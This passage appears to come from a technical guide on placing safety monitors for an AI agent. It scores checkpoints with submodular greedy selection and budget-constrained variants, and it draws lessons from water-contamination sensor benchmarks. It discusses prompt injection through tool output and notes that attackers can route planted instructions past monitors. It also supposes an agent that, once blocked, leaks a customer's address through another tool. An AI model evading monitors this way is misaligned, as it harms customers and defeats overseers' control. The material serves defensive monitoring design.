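The shop may have only a rough idea of how often each failure happens, and more test runs don't make the weights more certain. It should therefore recalculate the scores under other plausible weights. The table below lists the weights for harmful request, injection, exceeded authority and private data, in that order.

| Weights | User input | Tool input | Tool output | Model output |
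|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 (the example) | 0.16 | **0.55** | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 0.25 each | 0.20 | **0.45** | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | **0.56** | 0.48 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.24 | **0.50** |

Tool input still ranks first under equal weights, but not when most failures begin with a harmful user or end with private data in the answer. The shop can also work out how far one weight has to move, with the other three kept in proportion, before another checkpoint overtakes tool input. User input does so once harmful requests make up about 65% of failures, up from 20% in the example. Model output does so once private data makes up a third, up from 10%, and tool output does so once injections make up about 83%.

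Second place is much less certain. Model output overtakes tool output if the share of private data rises from 10% to just over 14%, and a few more incidents could cause that rise.

So far the weights reflect only how often each failure happens. If the shop cares more about damage, it can multiply each weight by the typical harm of that failure and rescale the weights to add up to one. If private data in an answer did five times as much damage as any other failure, model output would score 0.42 and tool input 0.39. Below four and a half times, tool input would score higher. If the shop thinks the true figure is near four and a half, a better estimate of the damage would help it more than another 500 test runs.

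## Choosing a set of checkpoints under the budget

The scores so far rank checkpoints one at a time, but the shop can probably use more than one, and the two highest scorers may not make the best pair. Under the original weights, tool output scores slightly higher than model output when each is monitored alone, but model output is the better addition if the shop already monitors tool input. To compare sets of monitors, the shop needs a score that counts each caught run once, however many monitors catch it.

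### The score of a set

Suppose for now that monitors miss independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a whole set misses a failure is then the product of the miss rates, where a monitor's miss rate is one minus its detection rate. Write *w*ᵢ for the weight of failure *i* and *d*ᵢₘ for the rate at which monitor *m* detects it. The score of a set *S* is

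*F*(*S*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × (1 − ∏ₘ (1 − *d*ᵢₘ)),

where the sum runs over all failures and the product over the monitors in *S*. This is the share of failures in which at least one monitor in the set raises an alarm.

For tool input and tool output together, the four failures contribute:

- harmful request: 0.2 × (1 − 0.5 × 1) = 0.1
- injection: 0.4 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.352
- exceeded authority: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3 × 1) = 0.21
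- private data: 0.1 × (1 − 1 × 0.8) = 0.02

The total is 0.682. The two separate scores add up to 0.85, and the difference of 0.168 is the share of failures that both monitors would catch, all of them injections.

Tool input and model output together score 0.711. Injections account for 0.28 of tool output's score of 0.30, but tool input already catches 60% of them. Model output loses less of its score to overlap with tool input because part of that score comes from private data in the answer, which tool input never catches. The best three checkpoints are tool input, tool output and model output, which together score 0.805. All four score 0.853. These figures are too high when monitors miss the same runs, as real monitors often do.

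### Why each monitor adds less than the one before

The marginal gain of a monitor is what it adds to the set already chosen. Subtracting *F*(*S*) from the score of *S* with monitor *m* added leaves

gain of *m* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × *d*ᵢₘ × ∏ⱼ (1 − *d*ᵢⱼ),

where the product runs over the monitors *j* already in *S*. In other words, a new monitor gets credit only for failures that all the others missed. Each monitor that joins *S* multiplies the terms by another number between zero and one, so the gain of *m* can shrink or stay the same but never grow. Tool output, for example, adds 0.30 to an empty set, 0.132 after tool input and 0.094 after tool input and model output.

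A score with this property is submodular. *F* is also monotone. No term in the gain is negative, so adding a monitor never lowers *F*. *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control* (Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith, 2026) illustrates both properties with overlapping discs that represent the areas sensors cover. The more area the chosen discs already cover, the less new area another disc can add.

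*F* is monotone and submodular whether or not the monitors' misses are independent, though independence does affect its values. The disc example still applies if recorded failures replace the area and each monitor covers the failures it catches. A new monitor adds only the failures that it catches and the others missed, and this number can't rise as the set grows, however the monitors overlap.

Some changes the shop might make also preserve submodularity. Dutta and colleagues list weighted sums of submodular functions as submodular, so the shop can weight each failure by the damage it does, as long as no weight is negative. The function also stays submodular if some monitors are fixed in advance and only the additional gains from the others are counted. If the shop's contract requires a filter on replies, the shop can treat that filter as given and use the same methods to choose the remaining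 monitors.

### Greedy selection with equal costs

Greedy selection adds the monitor with the largest marginal gain, recalculates the gains and repeats. In the example, it picks tool input first (a gain of 0.55), then model output (0.161), tool output (0.094) and user input (0.048). The greedy set happens to be the best one at every size here.

Greedy selection does not always find the best set. However, Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher (1978) proved in *An analysis of approximations for maximizing submodular set functions—I* that it always reaches at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the best possible score when the score is monotone, submodular and zero with no monitors, and the operator may choose a fixed number of monitors that each use the same amount of the budget.

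The proof compares the greedy set at any stage with the best set of *k* monitors, where *k* is the number the operator may choose. If the operator added the whole best set to the greedy set, the combined score would be at least the best set's score, because extra monitors never lower it. By diminishing returns, the increase is no larger than the sum of the gains from adding each of these *k* monitors to the greedy set by itself. So at least one of them would close 1/*k* or more of the gap between the greedy set's score and the best set's score. Greedy selection adds the monitor with the largest gain, so it closes at least that much of the gap at every step. After *k* steps, at most (1 − 1/*k*)ᵏ of the original gap is left, which is always less than 1/*e*, or about 0.37.

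For small sets, the same formula gives a higher guarantee, 75% of the optimum for two monitors and 70% for three. An operator can raise it further with more computation, using a method that Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) studied in *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*. The method tries every possible starting set of a given size and completes each one greedily. With three monitors to choose, trying every possible first monitor raises the guarantee from 70% to 83%. They proved that no method with the same order of computation can guarantee more.

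For large problems, no fast method can guarantee more than about 63% of the best possible result, unless P = NP. Feige proved this limit in *A Threshold of ln n for Approximating Set Cover* (1998) for max k-cover, where the task is to pick *k* sets that together contain as many points as possible. The limit also applies to monitor placement, because max k-cover is the special case where the points are equally common failures and each monitor detects a given failure either always or never. More precisely, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a share above 1 − 1/*e* by any fixed margin unless P = NP, which would mean that fast algorithms exist for a huge class of problems that most computer scientists believe have none.

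Both results are for the worst possible table. Greedy selection has a better guarantee when the monitors in a table overlap less. Curvature measures this overlap as the largest share of its solo score that any monitor loses when it is added after all the others. In the example, the user-input monitor loses the most, falling from 0.16 alone to 0.048 when added last, so the curvature is 0.7. Dutta and colleagues give the guarantee for curvature *c* as (1 − *e*⁻ᶜ)/*c*, which is 72% here. If no two monitors overlapped, the curvature would be zero and greedy selection would always find the optimum.

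All these percentages assume that the table's weights and detection rates are correct. Model output is the best checkpoint to pair with tool input when injections make up 40% of failures, as in the table. If their true share is above about 48%, and the other failures keep their relative proportions, tool output becomes the better choice, at least when both checkpoints use the same amount of the budget.

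### When the checks cost different amounts

In the example, a monitor at tool output uses 20 units of the budget per run, while one at model output uses one. With only four checkpoints, the shop can list all 16 possible sets, including the empty one, and the units each uses. The sets in bold score higher than every other set that uses the same number of units or fewer.

| Checkpoints | Cost per run | *F*(*S*) |
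|---|---|---|
| User input | 1 | 0.160 |
| **Model output** | 1 | **0.270** |
| **User input, model output** | 2 | **0.366** |
| **Tool input** | 10 | **0.550** |
| User input, tool input | 11 | 0.630 |
| **Tool input, model output** | 11 | **0.711** |
| **User input, tool input, model output** | 12 | **0.759** |
| Tool output | 20 | 0.300 |
| User input, tool output | 21 | 0.460 |
| Tool output, model output | 21 | 0.498 |
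| User input, tool output, model output | 22 | 0.594 |
| Tool input, tool output | 30 | 0.682 |
| User input, tool input, tool output | 31 | 0.762 |
| **Tool input, tool output, model output** | 31 | **0.805** |
| **All four** | 32 | **0.853** |

The 12-unit set catches 89% of the failures that all four monitors would catch and uses less than 40% of the units. Monitoring tool output takes the other 20 units and adds about nine percentage points to the share of failures caught. These figures weight all failures equally, so a team most concerned about injections may still find the extra 20 units worthwhile.

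With a checking budget of 11 units, the best set in the table is tool input plus model output, at 0.711. A natural method that doesn't use the table reaches only about half that score. It repeatedly picks the monitor with the largest gain per unit, among those that fit in the remaining budget. It picks model output first, at 0.27 per unit, and then user input, which gains 0.096 for one unit, compared with 0.441 for ten from tool input. The remaining nine units are too few for tool input, so the method stops at 0.366 with most of the budget unused.

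The result can be far worse than half. *Revisiting Modified Greedy Algorithm for Monotone Submodular Maximization with a Knapsack Constraint* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2020) gives a simple case with two candidates. For example, suppose the budget is 100 units, one monitor uses all 100 and catches every failure, and another uses one unit and catches 2% of failures. The procedure takes the small monitor first because it has twice the gain per unit. The large one then no longer fits, so the operator catches 2% of failures instead of all of them. If the small monitor used less budget and caught proportionally fewer failures, the result could be arbitrarily close to zero.

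Choosing monitors greedily by gain alone is no safer, because it ignores how much of the budget each one uses. Suppose one monitor catches 11% of failures and uses the whole budget, while ten others each catch a different 10% and use a tenth of the budget. Greedy selection picks the first monitor and stops at 11%, although the other ten together would have caught every failure.

### Repairs for the cost problem

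The simplest fix is to run greedy selection by gain per unit of budget, compare the result with the best single monitor that fits the budget, and keep whichever scores higher. In the example, this selects the tool-input monitor alone, which scores 0.55. Baliga, Xie and Byju (2026) proved that this method always reaches at least 42.9% of the optimum, and that no higher guarantee is possible for it (*Greedy+Singleton for knapsack-constrained monotone submodular maximization has approximation ratio exactly β*).

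Older work gives other figures for it. Baliga and colleagues trace the proved guarantees from 31.6% upwards. Many papers quote 39.3%, but the original proof had a gap, which Tang and colleagues closed before raising the figure to 40.5%. Kulik, Schwartz and Shachnai (2021), in *A Refined Analysis of Submodular Greedy*, looked for cases where it performs badly. The worst one they found left the true value between 42.7% and 42.945%.

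A second repair replaces the single monitor with another greedy run, which ranks candidates without regard to cost but still skips any that do not fit the budget. This rule comes from CELF, a selection system that Leskovec and colleagues published in 2007. In the example, the second run takes tool input and then model output, which gives the optimum of 0.711. Baliga and colleagues proved that this repair has the same worst case, 42.9%. The repair never does worse than the comparison with a single monitor, because the second run starts with the best single monitor and only adds to it.

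The worst case requires an unusual table. Baliga and colleagues construct one with two valuable items that each use about 46% of the budget, a small item that uses the rest, and many fillers that each use very little. Each filler duplicates a small part of the valuable items' value but provides slightly more value per unit of budget. For an agent's operator, the valuable items might be two thorough language-model monitors, and the fillers might be keyword rules that each catch a few of the same failures. Greedy selection keeps adding rules until neither monitor fits in the remaining budget.

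This problem is unlikely when every candidate monitor uses a small share of the budget. If none uses more than a tenth, greedy selection by gain per unit of budget reaches at least 59% of the optimum without any repair. If the limit is a quarter, it reaches at least 53%. For the kettle shop, monitoring tool input uses 91% of the 11 units, so greedy selection without repair has no such guarantee.

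When the best remaining monitor doesn't fit the budget, the program should skip it and go on to the next, because stopping there lowers the guarantee to 35.8%. The program should also divide each monitor's gain by its cost. Some programs divide by a power of the cost, such as its square root, to adjust how strongly they favour lower-cost monitors. Baliga and colleagues show that any power other than one removes the guarantee, even with the single-monitor comparison.

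Stronger guarantees require more computation. Greedy+Max finds the one extra monitor that would most improve each stage of the greedy run, including the initial empty set. It guarantees at least half of the optimum. In the example, it adds tool input to the stage that contains only model output and reaches 0.711. Baliga and colleagues recommend it over the simple repairs for operators who care about the worst case, since an ordinary greedy run already calculates the gains that Greedy+Max needs.

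Sviridenko showed in 2004 how to restore the 63% guarantee that holds when all monitors cost the same. His method tries every starting set of up to three monitors that fits the budget, extends each by repeatedly adding the monitor with the highest gain per unit of cost, and keeps the best result. Dutta and colleagues say this takes on the order of *n*⁵ evaluations of the score for *n* candidates, and note that practitioners often use the faster method instead.

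| Method | Guaranteed share of the optimum | Score in the example with a budget of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy by gain per cost | None | 0.366 |
| The same, or the best single monitor | 42.9% | 0.550 |
| The same, or greedy by gain alone | 42.9% | 0.711 |
| Greedy+Max | 50% | 0.711 |
| Greedy from every starting set of up to three | 63% | 0.711 |
| Every subset | 100% | 0.711 |

The last row is the obvious choice for four checkpoints, because a spreadsheet can score all 16 sets in a moment. The full list also provides information that the best set alone does not. For instance, one more unit of budget would let the shop add user input and raise the score from 0.711 to 0.759. The plain greedy method, which falls short at the current budget, would then have room for tool input and also reach 0.759.

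### From four checkpoints to 240 candidates

The list of candidate monitors grows quickly when an operator treats each tool separately. Suppose an agent has 40 tools, and the operator can check the input or the output of each one with a rule, a small classifier or a language model. That makes 40 × 2 × 3 = 240 candidates and about 10⁷² possible sets. More than 10¹⁷ of those sets have exactly ten monitors. A greedy algorithm that picks ten has to compute at most 2,355 marginal gains, with 240 for the first pick, 239 for the second, and so on.

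Lazy evaluation uses diminishing returns to reduce the number of gains the program must calculate. A candidate's gain never rises from one round to the next, so its last calculated gain is an upper limit on its current one. The program sorts the candidates by their last calculated gains and recalculates only the top one. If the new gain is higher than the next candidate's last calculated gain, no other candidate can beat it, so the program picks it without recalculating the rest. Otherwise, the program puts the candidate back in the list according to its new gain and tries the next one.

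In the kettle shop's table with equal costs, the program picks tool input first. It then recalculates the gain for tool output, which falls from 0.30 to 0.132 and moves down the list. Next it recalculates model output and gets 0.161. This is just above user input's old gain of 0.16, so the program picks model output without recalculating user input.

Skipping one calculation saves little time, but the savings grow with the length of the list. According to Dutta and colleagues, lazy evaluation is often faster by orders of magnitude in practice. In the worst case, it is no faster. Lazy evaluation picks exactly the same set as ordinary greedy selection if both break ties in the same way, so every guarantee still holds.

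Whether an operator needs lazy evaluation depends on how long each gain takes to calculate. If the detection rates are already in a table, a computer can calculate 2,355 gains almost instantly. Lazy evaluation becomes useful when the operator repeats the selection many times, for example under hundreds of different weightings. Sviridenko's method would need a greedy run from every starting set that fits the budget, out of about 2.3 million sets. For much longer lists, a randomized version of the greedy algorithm evaluates only a sample of the candidates in each round, but its guarantee is slightly lower.

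After a large selection, the operator can also check how good the result is without knowing the optimum. The inequality in the greedy proof holds for any set, so the optimum is at most the current score plus the gains from adding the other checkpoints that a set within the budget could contain. In the budget example, tool input and model output together score 0.711. The only other checkpoint that a set within 11 units could contain is user input, which would add 0.048, because tool output alone takes 20 units. No set within the budget can therefore score above 0.759, so the chosen set achieves at least about 94% of the optimum. Tang and colleagues derive a similar bound from the greedy run. In their tests on viral marketing, where the task is to choose people to spread a message, the bound typically guaranteed a much higher share of the optimum than the general 40.5%.

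An operator may want to limit how many monitors share a place, for example by allowing only one of the three monitor types on each side of each tool, since three checks on the same text would catch many of the same failures. With that rule and a fixed number of monitors that each use the same share of the budget, plain greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least half of the best possible value, instead of 63%.

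A list of 240 candidates also needs 240 columns of detection rates, and most would be estimated from only a few test runs. Greedy selection then tends to pick monitors whose rates were overestimated by chance, which makes the chosen set look better than it is. The operator can correct for this by scoring the final set on recorded failures not used in the selection.

### When the guarantee fails

Everything above relies on a monotone, submodular score, and some common ways of using monitors break one property or the other.

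An operator might act only when two monitors agree, to avoid interrupting honest customers. A single monitor then catches nothing, however accurate it is, so every first gain is zero and greedy selection has no basis for its first pick. In the example, tool output adds nothing to an empty set but 0.168 to a set that contains tool input, so its gain grows instead of shrinking. The best pair is now tool input and tool output, which beats tool input and model output by 0.168 to 0.109, because the overlap that lowered their score before now produces it. If greedy selection started with user input, the best it could reach with a second monitor would be 0.08.

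Scores that are only roughly submodular have a weaker guarantee, which depends on the submodularity ratio, γ. This ratio compares the sum of what several monitors add separately with what they add together. For equal costs, Dutta and colleagues give the guarantee as 1 − *e*⁻ᵞ, which is 63% when γ is one. Under the agreement rule, two monitors add nothing separately but something together, so both γ and the guarantee are zero.

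*F* does not account for false alarms. Suppose one run in 100 goes wrong, each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless items, and the errors are independent. Over 10,000 runs, monitors at user input, tool input and model output would catch about 76 of the 100 failures and interrupt about 1,125 harmless runs. Adding a monitor at tool output means ten more checks per run. It would catch about nine more failures and interrupt about 840 more harmless runs, or roughly 90 for every extra catch. If the shop thinks a caught failure is worth at most 50 interruptions, the fourth monitor makes the set worse.

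A score that subtracts the harm of false alarms can therefore fall as the set grows. Stopping when no remaining monitor has a positive gain doesn't restore the guarantee. Dutta and colleagues give a case where one option scores slightly more than any other but makes all the others worthless once chosen. Greedy selection picks that option and stops, even though the others together would have scored many times as much. A randomized version guarantees about 37% of the optimum on average when the score is never negative, but a penalty for false alarms can easily make it negative.

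It may be simpler to keep *F* as it is and set a separate limit on false alarms. If the shop accepts interruptions in at most 12% of harmless runs and each check has a 1% false alarm rate, it can make 12 checks per run, which rules out monitoring both tool output and tool input. *F* stays monotone, but the shop now has two budgets, and the theorem of Baliga and colleagues covers only one budget. The same happens if the shop limits both money and waiting time. With 16 sets, the shop can test each one against every limit.

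The guarantee would not cover a shop that might want to maximize its catch rate on whichever failure it catches least often, instead of its average catch rate over all failures. That goal takes the minimum of several functions, and the minimum of two submodular functions need not be submodular, as Krause and Golovin note in their survey of the field.

The hardest case to handle is a block that changes what the agent does next. *F* treats the path of each failure as fixed, but an agent whose call is rejected may try another way. Suppose the shop also gives its agent a mail tool. A monitor stops the agent from putting the customer's address into a web search, so the agent emails the address to the manufacturer instead. With a monitor only on the search tool, the address leaks by email, and with one only on the mail tool, it leaks through the search, which the agent tries first. Monitoring both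 tools prevents the leak. Each monitor adds more when the other is already in the set, as under the agreement rule, so greedy selection could reject both.

Blocks can also change how many checks a run triggers, as the StepGuard timings suggested, so a set of checkpoints may use more or less of the budget than the same checkpoints would use separately. Replaying old logs doesn't show either effect, because the agent in a log never responds to the new monitor.

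To measure these effects, the shop has to run the agent with the monitors switched on. It can use the table to choose which sets to test. With a budget of about 12 units, three candidates stand out: tool input alone, tool input with model output, and both of these with user input. The shop should test each set on the same tasks and count the failures that still cause harm, the harmless runs that get interrupted, and the checks the agent triggers.

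## What water-contamination benchmarks show about placement

The shop's table has four columns and invented detection rates, so it can't show how well greedy selection works on a large, realistic problem. Water researchers ran that test in 2006, when 15 teams of academics and practising engineers designed sensor layouts for the same two water networks and the organisers scored them all with the same software. *The Battle of the Water Sensor Networks (BWSN)* (Ostfeld, Uber and colleagues, 2008) reports the results.

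### The competition

Both networks were models of real systems, altered to hide their identity. The small one had 168 pipes and 126 nodes, which are mostly points where pipes meet or customers draw water. The large one had 12,523 nodes and 14,822 pipes. The teams had to place five sensors on each network, and then 20.

In the base case, somebody injects a contaminant at one node for two hours, with every node and starting time equally likely. The EPANET simulator calculates how the contaminant spreads. Sensors are assumed to detect any trace of it immediately, and nobody is assumed to drink contaminated water after that. To score the layouts, the organisers simulated 37,152 events on the small network, one for each combination of node and five-minute starting time in a day, and 25,054 events on the large network, two for each node.

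They scored each layout on four measures:

- the average time from injection to first detection
- the average number of people who become infected or ill because of what they drank before detection
- the average volume of contaminated water consumed before detection
- the share of events detected

Most teams used some form of automated search. One team used greedy selection and describes its work in more detail in *Efficient Sensor Placement Optimization for Securing Large Water Distribution Networks* (Krause, Leskovec and colleagues, 2008). An engineer named Trachtman instead chose locations by judgement, considering factors including population, water pressure and critical customers. The table compares four of the 14 designs the organisers tabulated, for five sensors on the small network.

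| Design | Detection time | People affected | Contaminated water consumed | Events detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trachtman | 391 min | 142 | 2,504 gal | 23.7% |
| Berry's team | 542 min | 140 | 2,459 gal | 60.9% |
| Krause and colleagues | 842 min | 181 | 3,992 gal | 75.6% |
| Dorini's team | 1,068 min | 258 | 7,983 gal | 80.1% |

### Why nobody won

In the table, the design with the shortest detection time caught the fewest events, and the design with the longest caught the most. The organisers had no agreed way to trade one measure against another, so instead of naming a winner they counted non-dominated designs, those for which no other design is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

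The organisers compared designs on two measures at a time, pairing the share of events detected with each of the other three measures. With ten combinations of network, case and number of sensors, this made 30 comparisons. Krause's team had a non-dominated design in 26 of them, Berry's team in 21, two other teams in 20 each, and Trachtman in three. The count doesn't show how large the differences were, and some teams did not submit designs for every combination.

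The first three measures also have a flaw: their averages leave out events that no sensor detected, so a layout that catches only the quickest events gets an excellent average detection time. If every undetected event on the small network counted as 72 hours, the least time that could remain in the simulation, Trachtman's average would rise from 6.5 hours to about 56, and that of Krause's team from 14 hours to about 28, so their order would reverse.

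Ostfeld and colleagues left these events out because many injections at the edge of a network produce small plumes that never reach a sensor. If each counted as a very long delay, the search would put reducing missed events above everything else and move sensors away from the centre, even though these plumes do little harm. The organisers acknowledge that it would have been better to include missed events when counting the people affected, because a small plume adds little to that total.

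The ranking also depends on how the measures are combined. Aral, Guan and Maslia (2009), in *Optimal Design of Sensor Placement in Water Distribution Networks*, rescaled the four measures and averaged them. Berry's team then came first in 12 of 16 rankings, and the paper's own design usually came second. Krause's team ranked much lower, but this result is probably a mistake. On the large network, Krause's and Berry's teams found the same five locations by different methods. The 2009 paper lists Krause's locations with every node number too high by one, apparently because the two teams numbered the nodes differently.

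The organisers concluded that they could not give general guidelines for placing sensors, and that engineers need calculation to support their judgement. For example, most of the designs put no sensors at sources, tanks or pumps, though these may seem natural places for them.

### Penalty reduction

Krause's team avoided the problem of missed events by scoring how much harm a layout prevents. Each contamination *i* has a penalty πᵢ(*t*), the harm done if the first detection comes at time *t*. The penalty can stay level or rise with time, but it never falls. If no sensor ever detects the event, the penalty is πᵢ(∞). For a set of sensors *S* that first detects event *i* at time *t*ᵢ(*S*), the expected penalty reduction is

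*R*(*S*) = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ × (πᵢ(∞) − πᵢ(*t*ᵢ(*S*))),

where *w*ᵢ is the probability of the event. A missed event contributes zero, so a layout gains nothing by ignoring slow events.

The same formula covers all four measures. For detection time, the penalty is the time itself, up to some maximum. For the share of events detected, Leskovec (2017, lecture slides) sets the penalty to zero for any detection and one for a miss. *R* is then the share of events caught. This is the same as the score *F* from the shop's table when each monitor either always or never catches a given failure.

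Penalty reduction is submodular. For example, suppose a contamination would affect 1,000 people if undetected. One sensor would detect it after it had affected 100 people, and another after 400. The first sensor alone protects 900 people and the second alone protects 600, but together they protect only 900, because the first alarm has already ended the harm.

The proof compares a small set of sensors with a larger set that contains it and therefore detects each event at least as early. If a new sensor is slower than both sets to detect an event, it adds nothing to either. If it is faster than the small set but not the larger one, it can help only the small set. If it is faster than both, both end up with the same penalty, and the small set gains at least as much because its penalty was at least as high before. The small set therefore gains at least as much on every event, and so also in the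 weighted sum over events.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the best possible penalty reduction when all sensors cost the same. This guarantee does not apply to the penalty that remains. Krause and colleagues prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee any approximation for the remaining penalty unless P = NP.

With no sensors on the small network, a contamination would affect 899.7 people on average. Ten greedily placed sensors cut this to 91.3, and the team calculated that no ten sensors could cut it below 73.8. The greedy layout achieves about 98% of the best possible reduction, but it may still leave up to 24% more people affected than the best layout would.

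### Greedy selection on 3.6 million events

For the large network, Krause's team simulated an event at every node for every five-minute starting time in a day, about 3.6 million events. At roughly four seconds each, the simulations would have taken one computer about 170 days. Twenty ordinary desktop computers could run them in about nine days.

The full results would have filled 47 terabytes, but scoring a layout requires only the time at which each location would detect each event and the penalty at that time. Most events reach few locations, and the program can skip the other locations because they contribute zero. This cut the data to about 16 gigabytes, which fit in one server's memory and let the program score any layout in a fraction of a second. Lazy evaluation made selecting 20 sensors about 30 times faster, so it took less than an hour.

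On the small network, an exact method confirmed that greedy selection had found the best layouts of up to six sensors for detection time. On the large network, the team used the kind of upper bound described earlier. It showed that the greedy layout of 20 sensors achieved at least 95% of the best possible reduction in contaminated water consumed. For detection time, the bound guaranteed only 80%, though the team expects the true figure to be much higher.

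Four simple rules did much worse: placing sensors at the nodes with the most people, the most connecting pipes, the highest flow or the widest pipes. None was significantly better than random placement at reducing the number of people affected. On a third network, a real city system with about 21,000 nodes, it took 21 randomly placed sensors to match five greedily placed ones.

The returns from adding sensors diminish faster on some measures than on others. On the small network, two sensors prevented almost all consumption of contaminated water, while the score for detection time kept rising slowly as the team added more. On the large network, detecting every event would take more than 2,000 sensors, but 23 would detect every event that reaches at least 500 nodes.

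### How the objective changes the layout

Krause's team also placed 20 sensors on the large network with different goals:

| Goal | Events detected | Reduction in people affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest people affected | 34% | 83% |
| A balance of the two | 42% | 78% |
| Most events detected | 45% | 50% |

The balanced layout loses little on either measure. The layout that detects the most events gains three percentage points of detection but prevents far less harm, because many of the extra events are small. Choosing between people affected and water consumed made little difference with more than five sensors, since both depend on how much water people draw at each node.

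Changing the objective can change every sensor location. Aral and colleagues designed two five-sensor layouts for the small network that had no location in common. One combined all four measures and detected 67% of events, and the other was designed only for detection and detected 82%.

*Data-driven strategic sensor placement for detecting disinfection by-products in water distribution networks* (Magklis and Kamilaris, 2025) found a similar effect in a real network of 227 nodes in Coimbra, Portugal. It examined where to put sensors that detect chemicals formed when chlorine reacts with natural matter in the water. The expected detection time was 35 hours with five sensors and less than five hours with 60. Adding more than 60 helped much less, but even 60 sensors would cover more than a quarter of the nodes.

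The 35-hour layout put its five sensors where the simulation predicted high concentrations of these chemicals. When the goal was to protect the most consumers, the program moved the sensors towards dead ends, to nodes that serve many households. When the goal was only to minimise detection time, it put all five close together near the tank, where chlorinated water arrives within minutes.

The layout near the tank shows how a poorly chosen measure can mislead. The program measured how soon water from the tank reaches a sensor, but the chemicals can also form further along the pipes, where these five sensors would miss them. A monitor at user input likewise checks early but misses whatever enters the loop later.

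The Coimbra figures are also less certain than they look. The utility had measured most of the relevant water properties at only three nodes and only every few months, so Magklis and Kamilaris generated synthetic data for the rest. They also assumed that the sensors never fail.

### Late responses and unreliable sensors

The competition included a case in which people keep drinking contaminated water for three hours after the first alarm. With five sensors on the small network, this delay raised the number of people affected for every design. But it may not require a different layout. Ostfeld and colleagues cite later research on the two networks, which found that good layouts were similar for the base case, the delayed response and a longer injection.

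Penalty reduction can include a fixed delay without losing its guarantee. For a three-hour delay, the program uses the total harm done by three hours after the alarm instead of the harm done by the time of the alarm. This total still never falls as detection gets later, so the same proof applies.

In another case, the contaminant entered at two places at once. With 20 sensors on the small network, every design detected more than 80% of events, because the sensors had two chances to detect each event.

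None of these cases included sensors that miss contamination passing through them. De Winter, Palleti and colleagues studied such sensors in *Optimal placement of imperfect water quality sensors in water distribution networks* (2019), using a simplified 150-node model of Bangalore's network. They placed six sensors to protect against contamination at nine vulnerable points. Their score gave equal weight to detection, speed, harm and the ability to identify the source.

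When each sensor's detection rate fell to 98%, moving one sensor gave a better score than the layout that was best for perfect sensors. By 93%, the best layout had two pairs of sensors on neighbouring nodes, so that one sensor in each pair could catch what the other missed. The benefit was small, though. At 90%, the new layout scored 0.800 and the original 0.793.

Both layouts scored much lower than the 0.994 that the original layout achieved with perfect sensors. Missed detections explain little of the drop, most of which had already occurred at a detection rate of 99%. The main cause is that imperfect sensors make the source harder to identify. If only a downstream sensor raises an alarm, the contaminant may have entered just above it, or further upstream and passed a sensor that failed. In this network, an operator can be certain of the source for only three of the nine points, however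 many imperfect sensors there are.

de Winter and colleagues assume that sensors fail independently. A second sensor next to the first would help less if both tended to miss the same contaminations. This matters more for the shop, because two copies of one classifier may well make the same mistake when they read similar text. Monitors for agents can also have much lower detection rates than these sensors, such as the 16% that Llama Guard 3 achieved on injected tool calls.

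### What carries over to agents

Krause's team simulated each event once and then scored many layouts, and the shop can do the same with its agent. It would run the agent on a set of test tasks with monitors that only record. For each failure, it would store when each monitor first raised an alarm and how much damage the agent had done by then. It could then score any set of monitors from these records without running the agent again. One monitor at all four checkpoints would make 22,000 checks over 1,000 runs with ten tool calls each, which takes about 37 minutes at 0.1 seconds per check.

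Test tasks should include rare but severe failures. On the large water network, the average contamination reached about 2% of the nodes, but a few spread very widely. Krause's team warns that a small random sample would probably miss those few. Incident records have the same problem. If one failure in 200 is catastrophic, a record of 50 failures has a 78% chance of including no catastrophic ones.

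Diminishing returns also carry over, because the proof for penalty reduction uses no facts about water. This holds as long as damage never shrinks with time, the first alarm ends the harm, and the monitors do not otherwise change the run. The shop can then use penalty reduction to choose monitors by the damage they prevent rather than the number of failures they catch.

The poor results of simple rules are a weaker guide to monitoring agents, because they come from water networks. They are still a reason for the shop to calculate marginal gains before it puts a monitor on the tool the agent calls most often.

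Of the water-benchmark findings, the effect of the objective applies most directly to agent monitoring. The best single checkpoint in the shop's table also depends on whether the shop counts failures or damage, so the shop has to decide what it wants to prevent before it compares layouts.

### Where agents differ from pipes

EPANET can predict where a contaminant will go because water follows known physical laws, so the same demand and pump settings give the same result. Moderate errors in demand may not matter much. When de Winter's team varied the demand at each node by up to 25%, the best layout stayed the same in more than half of the trials, and the original layout always came within about 1% of the new best score.

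An agent can take different paths for the same request. It may open the recall page in one run and answer from the shop's database in another. The shop therefore has to run each test task several times and average the results, and repeat the tests when it changes the model or the tools.

A contaminant follows the same route whether or not there is a sensor on the way, so one simulation is valid for every sensor layout. But an agent may try another tool after a monitor blocks a call, so the stored records can't replace tests with blocking switched on. The water models also assume that an alarm ends all further harm, which a monitor doesn't guarantee if it rejects a single tool call and lets the run continue.

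The competition was a response to fears of terrorism, but its simulated attackers chose their injection points at random. A real attacker who knew where the sensors were would avoid them, and somebody who plants instructions for an agent can likewise choose a route with no monitor. Optimizing placement for the average score can't protect against such attackers, so defending against them requires an objective based on the worst case.

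False alarms also matter more for agents than for water systems. De Winter's team left them out because they do little harm compared with a missed contamination. The shop can't leave them out, because they add up over the many checks in a run.

The water problem is also much larger. There are about 10⁶³ ways to place 20 sensors on the large water network, but only 16 possible combinations of the shop's four checkpoints, so the shop has little use for the fast algorithms the water teams needed. Even the agent with 40 tools and 240 candidate monitors has a far smaller placement problem than the large water network does.

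Filling in the table is the hard part for the shop. The competition's sensors detected every trace of contaminant, so the simulator supplied the detection times directly. A monitor at tool output may miss the planted instruction even when it checks the recall page, and the shop can learn how often this happens only by testing. The monitor also runs on every tool call, so it has several chances to detect a failure that continues over many steps. But if it first detects the failure on the tenth call, the customer's address may already have left the shop.

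## Catching a failure before the damage is done

The shop's table counts a late alarm the same as an early one, so the shop also has to consider when each monitor would raise an alarm. Detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a failure and the first alarm after it. Added delay is the time a check makes the agent or the customer wait. Reducing one often increases the other. For example, a monitor on every tool call finds failures sooner but slows every call.

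### An injection at step 4

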